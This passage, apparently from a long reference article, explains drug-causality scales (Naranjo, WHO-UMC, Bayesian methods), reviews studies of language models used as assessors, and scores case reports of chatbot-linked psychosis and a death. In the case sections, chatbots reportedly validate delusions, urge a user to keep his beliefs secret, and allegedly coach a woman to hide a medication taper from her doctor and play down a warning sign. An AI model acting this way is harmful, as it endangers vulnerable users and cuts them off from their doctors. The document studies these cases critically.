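| 9. Had the patient ever reacted in this way to the drug or a related one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did any objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

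Totals run from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Question 3 is about dechallenge, or stopping the suspected product to see whether the event subsides. A "yes" earns only one point, presumably because many conditions get better by themselves. Question 4 is about rechallenge, or restarting the product to see whether the event returns. A return is much harder to attribute to coincidence. LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury, gives detailed instructions for both questions. A "yes" on rechallenge requires an unmistakable return of the reaction at a similar dose and by the same route, and a "no" subtracts a point only if someone tried rechallenge. Doctors are reluctant to try it when the first reaction was dangerous, so the scale also allows a "yes", worth two points, where the causal link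 is well known and rechallenge would be unethical.

On question 5, which covers alternative causes, a "yes" and a "no" are three points apart, as they are for timing and rechallenge. A "no" requires a systematic search for other causes, and an assessor who hasn't finished looking should answer "don't know". A risk factor does not count as an alternative cause. The answer to question 1 depends on the literature rather than the patient. An identical case gains a point once two detailed and convincing reports are in print, which puts the earliest victims of any new product at a slight disadvantage.

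Suppose a woman develops a rash three days after starting an antibiotic. The drug's label lists rashes (+1), the rash came after the first dose (+2) and faded when she stopped (+1), her doctor has ruled out other causes (+2), and a nurse saw it (+1). The total is 7, or "probable". If she also had a viral infection that could explain the rash, the score for other causes (question 5) would change from +2 to −1 and the total would fall to 4, or "possible".

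Seven is also the highest score available to a patient who has had no rechallenge, placebo, blood test, change of dose or earlier reaction, so most ordinary cases cannot be rated "definite". A "possible" rating is very easy to reach. A passenger who breaks a leg in a car crash while taking the same antibiotic scores 2 for timing, loses 1 for the crash and gains 1 for the X-ray. The total of 2 makes the broken leg a "possible" reaction to the antibiotic. A sensible assessor would reject that rating, because the written definition of "possible" also requires some resemblance to a recognised effect of the drug, but a program that only added up the points would keep it.

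### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala centre developed the WHO-UMC system with WHO's drug-monitoring programme. The assessor reads the whole report and chooses one of six categories, without scoring points.

| Category | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug can explain the event; it improves on dechallenge and, where appropriate, returns on rechallenge; it is a recognisable effect or a clearly identifiable clinical event |
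| Probable/likely | Reasonable timing; other explanations are unlikely; it improves on dechallenge; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain it; information on dechallenge may be missing |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else offers a plausible explanation |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more information and is seeking it |
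| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supply more |

The last two categories are an advantage over the Naranjo scale, on which a missing answer scores zero. A thin report can therefore get the same Naranjo total as a well-documented one with mixed evidence, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell them apart.

The WHO–UMC system leaves much to the assessor's judgment. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, class it as "global introspection" and note that its guidelines are intentionally non-explicit. Sources differ even on what the top category, "certain," requires. *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, from the New Zealand regulator Medsafe, requires the event to return on rechallenge only if rechallenge was appropriate. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026),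 in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, treated a positive rechallenge as a requirement. Hardly any case could count as certain under that rule, since their search of FDA's drug database for 2024 found evidence of a positive rechallenge in 6,228 of 1,484,350 reports, or 0.4%.

### Events after vaccination

Health services may vaccinate millions of healthy people within a few months, and some of those people will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. Others will faint because they are afraid of needles. WHO has a separate procedure for vaccines that allows for both. The assessor first confirms that the vaccination came before the event and that the diagnosis is valid, then works through four questions, which Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment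 of Individual Case Safety Reports*:

1. Do the patient's history, examination or tests confirm another cause? If so, the event is "inconsistent" with a causal link and the assessment stops.
2. Is there a known link with the vaccine itself, a defect in its quality, a mistake in giving it, or a stress response to being vaccinated? If so, and if the event fell within a plausible time window, it is "consistent" with a causal link.
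3. Is there a body of published evidence against a link? If so, the event is "inconsistent".
4. Do other factors allow a classification? These include a similar event in the past, with or without a vaccine, and whether this one could have happened without vaccination. The assessor chooses between "consistent", "inconsistent" and "indeterminate", or records the event as "unclassifiable" if the information is missing.

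The wording is rightly more modest than Naranjo's. In the version that Abate and colleagues give, a biologically plausible mechanism is enough for a yes to the main part of question 2, so a case can be classified as "consistent" based on plausibility and timing, without any further evidence from the patient. "Consistent with a causal link" is much weaker than "probably caused by the vaccine", and the two are not interchangeable.

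The branch for stress responses has no equivalent in the Naranjo scale. If a teenager faints at the sight of the needle, the procedure counts this as consistent with a causal link to immunisation, even though the vaccine's contents did not affect her. Separating the effects of a product's contents from the effects of using it would be useful for chatbots, because a user who chats for several nights might become ill from lost sleep, whatever the chatbot wrote.

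### From prior odds to a probability

Unlike any of these methods, Bayesian methods produce an actual probability. They start with the odds that the product caused the event, estimated before anyone looks at the details of the case, and multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each detail. The ratio is the chance of seeing that detail if the product caused the event, divided by the chance of seeing it if something else did.

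Take an invented drug. Three in 1,000 patients who take it have a seizure within a month, against two in 1,000 similar patients who don't. If the drug is responsible for the excess, it caused one of every three seizures among its users, so the prior odds are 1 to 2. One patient had her seizure within two days of starting. Suppose that 60% of seizures caused by the drug come this early but only 10% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and so

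posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/2 × 6 = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Suppose also that her seizures stopped when she came off the drug, and that this happens in 80% of cases caused by the drug and 40% of the others. The ratio of 80% to 40% is 2, so the odds double to 6 to 1 and the probability rises to 86%. An assessor may multiply the ratios like this only if the two details are independent of each other given the cause.

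If only the background rate changes, so that the event occurs in 20 in 1,000 people without the drug and 21 in 1,000 with it, the prior odds drop to 1 to 20. The same two details then raise the odds to 12 to 20, a probability of 38%. The patient's Naranjo score would be the same in both versions, because her history is identical and none of the scale's ten questions covers how common the event is among people who never took the drug.

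The numbers are hard to find. The prior comes from research on general causation, and the ratios come from earlier cases whose cause is known. An assessor judging whether a chatbot caused a delusion would have to guess all of them, but the guesses would be written down, so a critic could replace them and see how much the answer changed.

### How far assessors agree

In the original test of the Naranjo scale, assessors agreed much more when they used the scale. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 cases from medical journals using only the usual definitions of "definite", "probable" and so on. Kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 between pairs of assessors. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with the scale, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86.

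These results warrant caution because the assessors always used the scale second, on cases they had already seen, and because published case reports are unusually complete. Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies in which assessors agreed about equally well with and without the scale. The scale has also performed poorly for injuries to particular organs. LiverTox describes a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.17 with the Naranjo scale, but 0.71 with RUCAM, a scale designed for the liver. RUCAM has criteria for how soon the injury should appear, how fast it should resolve and which diagnoses to exclude. This difference is the best argument in the literature for building a scale around one kind of harm, though designing such a scale requires knowing the usual course of that harm.

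A newer method, the Liverpool tool, replaced Naranjo's points with a flowchart. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators applied it to 37 published cases and reached an overall kappa of 0.43. Mouton and colleagues then tested it on 48 hospital admissions in South Africa. For each case, two of their four assessors, chosen at random, used the Liverpool tool and the other two used the looser WHO-UMC categories. Agreement was higher with the WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61) than with the Liverpool tool (0.27). One explanation is that the flowchart made assessors skip questions, so information on rechallenge counted in only about half of the assessments. The assessors were also more familiar with the WHO-UMC style of judgment than with the new tool.

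| Assessors and cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues: 6 assessors, 63 published cases | Definitions only | 0.21–0.37 |
| The same, six weeks later | Naranjo scale | 0.69–0.86 |
| Spanish liver study: 2 assessors, 225 cases | Naranjo scale | 0.17 |
| The same | RUCAM | 0.71 |
| Liverpool developers: 7 assessors, 37 published cases | Liverpool tool | 0.43 |
| Mouton and colleagues: 4 assessors, 48 admissions | Liverpool tool | 0.27 |
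| The same | WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
| Ha and colleagues: 3 assessors, 337 drug-event pairs | WHO-UMC | 0.76 |

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the method, so small differences between rows mean little. The three experts who reached 0.76 in the last row missed their target of 0.50 in a first trial run, and had to discuss how to interpret the criteria before they could agree. Experts without such preparation can agree very poorly. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 study in which five senior specialists judged 31 drug-event pairs with a kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance.

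The methods also disagree with one another, so a published "probable" is hard to interpret without the name of the method. Naranjo's scores correlated well (0.82) with those from an older algorithm, but in three of the South African cases both WHO-UMC assessors chose "definite" and both Liverpool assessors chose "probable". *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten competing algorithms on 44 hospital cases.

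Most of the disagreement between assessors is about whether something else could have caused the event. On the Naranjo scale, it came from question 5, on alternative causes, which pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer with "don't know". In the South African study, it came from the equivalent question, on how likely an underlying disease was to have caused the event, and from a question on objective evidence. Clinicians were much more willing than pharmacists to rule out the disease. This is a problem for chatbot cases because nearly every psychiatric symptom has several possible causes.

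Missing information also makes causality harder to assess. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. A second report of the same event can fill some of the gaps. *Do healthcare professionals and patients provide the same kind of information* (Uppsala Reports, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 127 pairs of reports, in which a patient and a health professional had described the same event after a COVID-19 vaccination. The two groups supplied similar amounts of information relevant to cause, but in 85% of pairs at least half of what they wrote was complementary. Professionals gave more test results and clinical observations, while patients wrote more about supplements and the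 effect on their lives.

### Where cases end up

In published case reports, nearly all drug-event pairs are rated "possible" or "probable", as people who use these scales often remark. In routine data, where assessors also judge drugs that nobody seriously suspects, many pairs fall below "possible". The last row of the table comes from *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), in which experts scored a sample from the FDA's database.

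| Source of cases | Definite or certain | Probable | Possible | Doubtful or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 published cases, rated by their own authors (Naranjo) | 8% | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| The same cases, rated by the Liverpool developers | 21% | 53% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 48 hospital admissions (WHO-UMC) | 8% | 11% | 31% | 35% |
| 337 drug-event pairs from FDA's database (WHO-UMC) | 1.5% | 26% | 12% | 61% |
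| 1,562 drug-event pairs from FDA's database (Naranjo) | 0% | 0.6% | 44% | 56% |

The fourth row includes "certain" cases only because Ha and colleagues went looking for them. The gap between the first and last rows is largely due to selection. Doctors write up cases that look convincing, and journals are unlikely to publish a case that its own author rates as doubtful. Frequent "probable" ratings in published case reports therefore don't show how often a suspected product caused the harm.

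### What a score does and doesn't mean

The standard criticism of these scales is that their categories sound like probabilities but aren't. A Naranjo score of 7 doesn't correspond to a 70% chance, or any other known chance, that the drug was responsible. Nor does "probable" mean "more likely than not", the usual test in a civil court. Researchers could calibrate the scale only with a large set of cases whose true cause they knew, and no such set exists. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that observers who agreed "could also all be wrong".

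*Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a calibration. In a study of 3,459 hospital patients in Japan, one physician scored 1,579 suspected reactions, and two reviewers then judged 997 of them, or 63%, to be real. Among cases that scored 5 or more, they judged 94% to be real. This is some support for the "probable" category, but the standard was again expert opinion, formed in the same hospital study. The 94% also depends on the share of suspected reactions that were real overall, so a score of 5 or more would be right less often in a collection of reports where few suspicions were justified.

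The usual defence of the scales is that assessors have to show their reasons. Naranjo and colleagues could trace their disagreements to question 5 only because everyone had answered it separately. Mouton and colleagues go further and describe a causality rating as an expression of the rater's uncertainty, not a property of the reaction. They cite the view that disagreement is valuable information, which a method built to maximise agreement may suppress. This defence is good, but it applies only when assessors publish their answers to each question. Reporting only "Naranjo score: 6" gives false precision without the reasons behind the score.

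### Language models as assessors

The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, far more than experts can assess one by one. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether language models can assess them. The same tools might one day be useful for assessing chat logs, which can be far longer than drug reports.

The most careful test of the WHO-UMC categories is by Ha and colleagues. They took 55 reports, each with two or more drugs, and had three experts judge every drug separately, which gave 337 judgments. Four models, GPT-5.4, its mini version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then made the same judgments five times each under six styles of prompt. Kappa against the experts' majority verdict ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, matching the experts on 80% of judgments. The weakest combination of model and prompt matched them on 58%, slightly below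 the 61% an assessor would have scored by writing "unlikely" every time.

The models did worst on the "possible" category. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash matched only 28% of the experts' "possible" judgments, rating 41% as "unlikely" and 32% as "probable". Humans struggle with this category too, because the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Repeating the question did little to prevent errors, because each model's answers were consistent from run to run (kappa 0.73 to 0.92), so it tended to repeat its mistakes.

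Another recurring fault is filling gaps in the record. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues had GPT-5.2 apply the Naranjo scale to 723 reports, and its category matched the experts' in only 45% of them. The experts gave no points for timing in 99% of reports because the treatment dates were missing, but GPT-5.2 frequently inferred from context that the event had followed the drug and awarded two points. The study's headline figure of 72% agreement comes from 100 cases in which the researchers varied a randomness setting to match the experts' answers, which wouldn't be available for a new report.

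Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, found the same false certainty in small models trained on medical text, which gave firm answers where experts had answered "unknown". The best model agreed with the experts on 63% of 150 reports when it used the Naranjo scale. Its agreement fell to 23% with a stepwise WHO procedure, which the paper calls WHO-UMC but describes as the one for vaccines. The study's two experts agreed with each other on every question in every report. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement studies above, and it probably makes the benchmark look more reliable than it is.

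Older models also gave verdicts that conflicted with their own answers. Abate and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, together with the WHO vaccine questions. GPT-3.5 followed the full procedure in 34% of cases and Gemini in 7%. In 65 cases, Gemini rated the timing as plausible, which should have led to a verdict of "consistent", but gave a different verdict. This is easy to fix, since ordinary software can derive the verdict from the answers. Two human experts, by comparison, had a median agreement of 94% across the questions.

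The MARCA system divides the work among four AI agents, which search the literature, check the drug's label, look for objective evidence and reason about the case. Its Naranjo categories matched the experts' for 79% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. But a person, apparently the same junior assessor who had drafted the expert scores, converted the agents' output into scores, so the result doesn't show how well AI performs alone. Agreement was again weak on alternative causes, with a kappa of 0.27 despite 85% raw agreement.

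Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and they will probably make fewer reasoning errors. They still won't be able to recover a date that nobody wrote down or correct a bad rule in their instructions. MARCA's designers told the agent that looks for objective evidence to class every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, which scores no point on question 10. The LiverTox instructions award the point if a qualified person observed the event directly, so a psychiatrist's examination of a deluded patient ought to count. Under MARCA's rule, a chatbot user's delusion would lose that point even if a psychiatrist had examined him.

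## Case reports scored on the medical scales

Few published chatbot cases contain enough detail to score. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) tabulates 35 "cases" of possible psychiatric harm from chatbots, but most are reviews, commentaries or studies of groups, and only five concern a single patient. One of the five concerns the 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) read her chat logs, recorded her medication and described a relapse, so most questions on the medical scales have at least a partial answer.

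### The UCSF case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman, Ms A, who worked in medicine and understood how language models work but had never used a chatbot. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had no history of psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. She asked it some mundane questions, but also tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

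She spent a second sleepless night on the search. She pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also produced a long list of his traces online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, with delusions that included the belief that ChatGPT was testing her.

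Ms A's doctors tried three antipsychotics, tapered the venlafaxine and withheld the methylphenidate. Her delusions resolved on the third antipsychotic, cariprazine, with a sedative for sleep, and she went home after seven days. An outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the venlafaxine and methylphenidate. Ms A went back to ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5, named it "Alfred" and talked to it at length. Three months later she lost sleep while travelling by air, again believed she was in contact with her brother, and thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She was readmitted, restarted cariprazine and went home after three days.

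### Two Naranjo scores for one patient

Pierre and colleagues discuss cause at length but do not use a causality scale, so the scores below are this reference's own illustration. They cover the first episode, with the relapse counted as evidence. The strict column includes points only for what the doctors documented. The generous column shows the scores if each doubt is resolved in favour of a causal link, as far as a reasonable assessor could defend.

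| Question | Strict | Generous | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous conclusive reports | 0 | +1 | There were almost none at the time; a generous assessor would count later ones |
| 2. Event after exposure | +2 | +2 | The full delusion appeared during the second night of use |
| 3. Improvement on stopping | 0 | +1 | Nobody recorded a stop, but she may have paused in hospital |
| 4. Return on restarting | 0 | +2 | She relapsed while using ChatGPT, but without a recorded stop there is no clear restart |
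| 5. Alternative causes | −1 | 0 | Sleep loss, a stimulant and possible bipolar disorder; a generous assessor would doubt that any of them was enough alone |
| 6. Return on placebo | 0 | 0 | Nobody tried one |
| 7. Toxic level in the blood | 0 | 0 | There is nothing to measure |
| 8. Worse at a higher dose | 0 | +1 | Her conviction grew as the conversation went on |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot before |
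| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | Psychiatrists examined her |
| **Total** | **2 (possible)** | **8 (probable)** | |

The generous total is six points higher than the strict one and one point short of "definite". The strict total comes from the same three answers as the score for the passenger who broke a leg while taking an antibiotic, so on a strict reading the scale can't be used to distinguish Ms A's case from a coincidence.

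A "no" to question 5 would add two more points, but even the generous column does not include one, because Pierre and colleagues looked for other causes and found several. They think Ms A had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep.

Three of the six points come from questions 3 and 4, on dechallenge and rechallenge. Both depend on whether Ms A ever stopped using ChatGPT.

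### Whether she ever stopped

The published account is inconsistent about whether she stopped using chatbots before she relapsed. Pierre and colleagues write in the abstract that she relapsed after she "continued immersive use" of chatbots, but in the body that she "resumed" using ChatGPT after her discharge. "Resumed" implies a pause, most likely during her week in hospital, but they give no date for her last message before the pause or her first one after it. Abesadze and colleagues repeat the version in the abstract, so anyone who relied on their table would conclude that there had been no dechallenge.

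Patients may keep their phones in the hospital, so a hospital stay does not prove that she stopped using the chatbot. Checking the timestamps in her chat history would probably show whether she did in a few minutes, and future case reports should include them.

A documented pause would still be weak evidence, because in the same week Ms A also received antipsychotics, slept, and stopped taking a stimulant. The relapse is weak evidence too, because she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and lost sleep again. She had also moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so the relapse would hardly meet the LiverTox requirement of a similar dose and route. Pierre and colleagues note that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they count this against a causal role. It is weaker evidence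 against a causal role in the first episode, since a person who has had one psychotic episode may need less provocation for the next.

On the same history, methylphenidate scores 6, or "probable", against 2 for the chatbot on the strict reading. The drug's label warns of psychosis (+1). The patient's delusions appeared while she was taking it (+2), improved when her doctors withheld it (+1) and returned after she restarted it (+2). Other causes were present (−1), and psychiatrists examined her (+1). Much of the difference arises because hospital staff record when they stop a drug but not when a patient puts away her phone. The two scores are compatible, since the stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot may all have contributed. The Naranjo scale assesses one suspected cause at a time and cannot express a joint effect.

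### Why "possible" is the right WHO-UMC category

Ms A's first episode is "possible" on the WHO-UMC system. The timing is reasonable, but a drug or an illness could also explain the event, and information on dechallenge is missing. "Probable" would require other explanations to be unlikely, and sleep loss and a stimulant are likely explanations for a first psychosis. "Unlikely" would require an improbable timing, but the delusion formed during the conversation and concerned its subject. There is some case for "conditional", because the missing timestamps probably exist. However, even clear dechallenge data would leave the other explanations in place, so the final category would still be "possible".

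Neither method has a question about the chat log, which is the best evidence in the case. A television can be a passive object of delusion, for example when a patient believes the newsreader is sending her messages. Pierre and colleagues argue from the log that ChatGPT was more than this for Ms A, and conclude that it clearly played "a facilitating or mediating role". The log supports their conclusion for the content and firmness of the delusion, because Ms A built on material and reassurance from ChatGPT's replies. It is weaker evidence about onset, since she was already short of sleep and looking for her brother when she came to the chatbot. An assessor therefore has to decide which event to score. It is easier to defend the claim that the chatbot made a delusion worse than the claim that it started a psychosis, and a report that gives a single causality rating for both will probably mislead.

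Sleep loss is also hard to score under question 5. Her first 36 hours without sleep came before she opened ChatGPT, so they are a rival cause. She spent the second night talking to it, so the chatbot may have harmed her partly through that night's lost sleep. A chatbot scale would need a separate answer for such harm, just as the WHO vaccine procedure has a separate branch for stress.

### A case with fewer rival causes

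In August 2026 two Danish psychiatrists reported a case with far fewer possible causes other than the chatbot. The patient, a man in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no medication and used no drugs apart from a little alcohol. Blood tests, an electrocardiogram and a neurological examination were normal. He had been using ChatGPT for his master's thesis when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over roughly four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT's replies endorsed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. His family brought him to hospital about three months after the upload, by which time he had spent two days roaming the grounds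 of the Danish parliament and had contacted several politicians. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

His recovery is also easier to interpret than Ms A's in one respect, because he received only a single injection of a sedative, against his will, and never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, and after seven months he was well and in a full-time job. However, he kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies still confirmed his beliefs. Staff thought he was improving during this time, but he later explained that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. His apparent improvement is therefore weak evidence against the chatbot as a cause. Nobody reported when he stopped discussing his ideas with ChatGPT, so this case has no usable dechallenge either.

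He scores 3 and 7 by the same two standards applied to Ms A. The strict assessor gives him two points for timing and one for the psychiatric examination, and answers "don't know" on other causes. The generous assessor also gives him one point for later reports, one because his delusions grew as he used ChatGPT more, and two for the absence of another cause. His lowest score is higher than Ms A's, but his highest is lower because he had no relapse. Most clinicians would presumably find his case more convincing. Hers can still score higher on the Naranjo scale because a relapse earns two points, which a generous assessor can award even though her medication and sleep had also changed.

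The WHO-UMC category is again "possible", although closer to "probable". If his logs showed that he dropped the subject around the time of his discharge and recovered in the following weeks, "probable" would be a fair rating.

Some doubts would remain whatever the chat logs showed. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, and the patient's lack of earlier episodes does not rule out a recurrent illness. He was also under strain from a thesis he had to finish, a dying relative, serious illness newly diagnosed in both parents, and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. Mania makes people talk and write more, so heavy chatbot use could have been an early symptom. Drug safety specialists call this problem protopathic bias, as when a patient takes a medicine for the first signs of a disease and the medicine then appears to have caused it. The sequence in this case is some evidence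 against that explanation, because he uploaded the diary about a month before his family first noticed a change in him.

How the case came to light is another reason for caution. His doctors paid little attention to ChatGPT during his stay. About six months later he read a newspaper article about delusions linked to chatbots and contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full log. In drug safety this would count as a stimulated report. Hindsight could not have affected the log, since he and ChatGPT wrote it at the time, but it could have influenced his certainty that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. The psychiatrists' agreement with him adds little, although they concede that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

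### Harm that comes through advice

In both of these cases, the conversation itself is the suspected cause of the illness. A chatbot can also do harm when a user follows its advice and that act causes an injury. Assessing causality then means asking whether the user would have acted the same way without the chatbot, and whether the injury would have happened without the act. Medicine's causality scales cover only the second question, because a drug works the same way whoever recommended it.

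In the bromide case, the evidence for one link is much stronger than for the other. Abesadze and colleagues summarise the case of a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who developed paranoia and hallucinations after taking sodium bromide as a substitute for table salt. The evidence for the second link, from bromide to psychosis, is strong. Bromide was once a common sedative, and doctors have known for more than a century that it can build up in the body and cause psychosis. Laboratories can also measure it in blood, so question 7 of the Naranjo scale, which doesn't apply when the suspected cause is a conversation, can be answered here.

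The published descriptions of the first link differ in strength. Abesadze and colleagues write that misinformation from a chatbot "led to toxic exposure". Pierre and colleagues write that the same man took bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The title of the original report describes the case only as "influenced by use of artificial intelligence". A high Naranjo score for bromide would support none of these three causal claims. An assessor would need to know what the man asked and what ChatGPT replied. If he had asked what can replace chloride in a chemical process, bromide could have been a correct answer, and he might then have applied it to his diet on his own.

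Advice cases can at least enter the medical records when the act involves a medicine. In *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions*, Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues (2026), who work at French pharmacovigilance centres, treat this kind of harm as a drug safety matter. A centre that receives such a case can complete an ordinary case report form, with the medicine as the suspect product and a MedDRA term for the reaction, and can judge causality in the usual way because the judgment concerns the medicine. An analyst who searched a drug database by product would not find the chatbot, which would appear only in the narrative, and only if someone had asked the patient where the advice came from.

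Sometimes doctors can test the second link by reversing the act. Abesadze and colleagues summarise the case of a 19-year-old man with a first psychosis who spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called "Noah". Its replies validated his fear that "all chemicals are poisons", and he stopped taking his antipsychotic tablets reliably. His illness seemed resistant to treatment, but he improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, which he could not skip from day to day. His improvement is good evidence that missed doses were keeping him ill, although the doctors also worked on his chatbot use and social contacts. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused him to miss them, because many patients with a first psychosis distrust their medication without any encouragement.

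### The death of Bowen Wan

Both links are uncertain in the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy. The New York Times reported her story in *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, and no court has yet tested their allegations about ChatGPT's part in her death.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the complaint's timeline. Wan was taking 400 mg a day of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. She worried that it slowed her speech, and she had job interviews ahead because Amazon was eliminating her role. On 16 January 2026 she allegedly began following a plan from GPT-4o to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment on 29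 January, where she declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level. She died on or about 12 February, roughly two days after her dose would have reached zero under the plan.

The evidence on the first link, from advice to act, is unusually detailed. According to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation, the newspaper obtained her complete chat history of more than 270,000 messages over three years. After stopping the drug, she asked whether she should resume it and taper more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. Months earlier, she had asked about cutting up other pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT had approved. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that ChatGPT called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals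 told the Times they had never heard.

There is also evidence against causation. Wan's father told The New York Times that she had sometimes changed her medication on her own before, because of side effects and because she felt that the drugs were not working. She had a strong motive for reducing the dose and might have done so without a chatbot. But she made several decisions in those four weeks: to start, to follow a particular schedule, to conceal it, to refuse the blood test, and to continue after a warning sign. That sign came in early February, when she fell silent during a phone call with her father for longer than in her earlier seizures. When she described the episode to ChatGPT the next day, it replied that she need not worry so much about her health. An assessor could reasonably doubt that ChatGPT caused her to start and still think it likely that different replies would have led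 her to tell her doctor or go back on the drug.

Medical scales can address the second link, from the taper to the death. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and neither an injury nor the post-mortem explains it. Such deaths often follow a seizure, but the diagnosis does not require evidence of one, so Dupré's statement that Wan "died of a seizure" is more definite than the finding. The laboratory measured 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre after death, against the laboratory's usual range of 3 to 14. Drug levels can change after death, but a result this low is strong evidence that she had cut the dose drastically. It is a better guide than her own account. Her father recalls her saying in early February that she had cut the dose by only a quarter.

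The low level does not show that the taper killed her. People with uncontrolled epilepsy are at risk of SUDEP whatever they take, and several years earlier Wan had been having seizures almost daily while on medication. The taper was not clearly too fast, either. The US label for lamotrigine warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures and advises reducing the dose over at least two weeks, and her plan was for 25 days. But that advice is for doctors who have decided that a patient should come off the drug, and Wan's doctors had not decided this. The greater danger was probably that she ended up with almost no protection from a drug that, as far as her father knew, had been helping.

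If lamotrigine withdrawal is treated as "the drug" on the Naranjo scale, the death scores 3, or "possible". It gets one point because withdrawal is a recognised danger, two for timing and one for the post-mortem, and loses one because her epilepsy is another possible cause. The laboratory result adds nothing under question 7, which gives a point only for a toxic concentration. The scale was designed for harm from taking a drug, but if the parents are right, this harm came from not taking one.

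An assessor who wants an overall judgment has to multiply the two links. Let *p*₁ be the probability that she would not have tapered without the advice, and *p*₂ the probability that, if so, she would not have died without the taper. Then

probability that the advice caused the death = *p*₁ × *p*₂.

If *p*₁ were 70% and *p*₂ were 60% (invented values), the probability of the whole chain would be only 42%, even though each link is more likely than not. In the bromide case, *p*₂ is close to 1, so almost all of the uncertainty is in *p*₁. Assessors of advice cases should therefore rate each link separately and give the evidence for each rating. If a database records only a single "possible" or "probable", its users cannot tell which link the assessor doubted.

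### Which questions carry over to chatbots

Five of the Naranjo questions carry over to a conversation with at most small changes, three need a new definition, and two are empty.

| Question | Use for chatbots | What the assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | Carries over | A rule on whether reports about one model count for the next |
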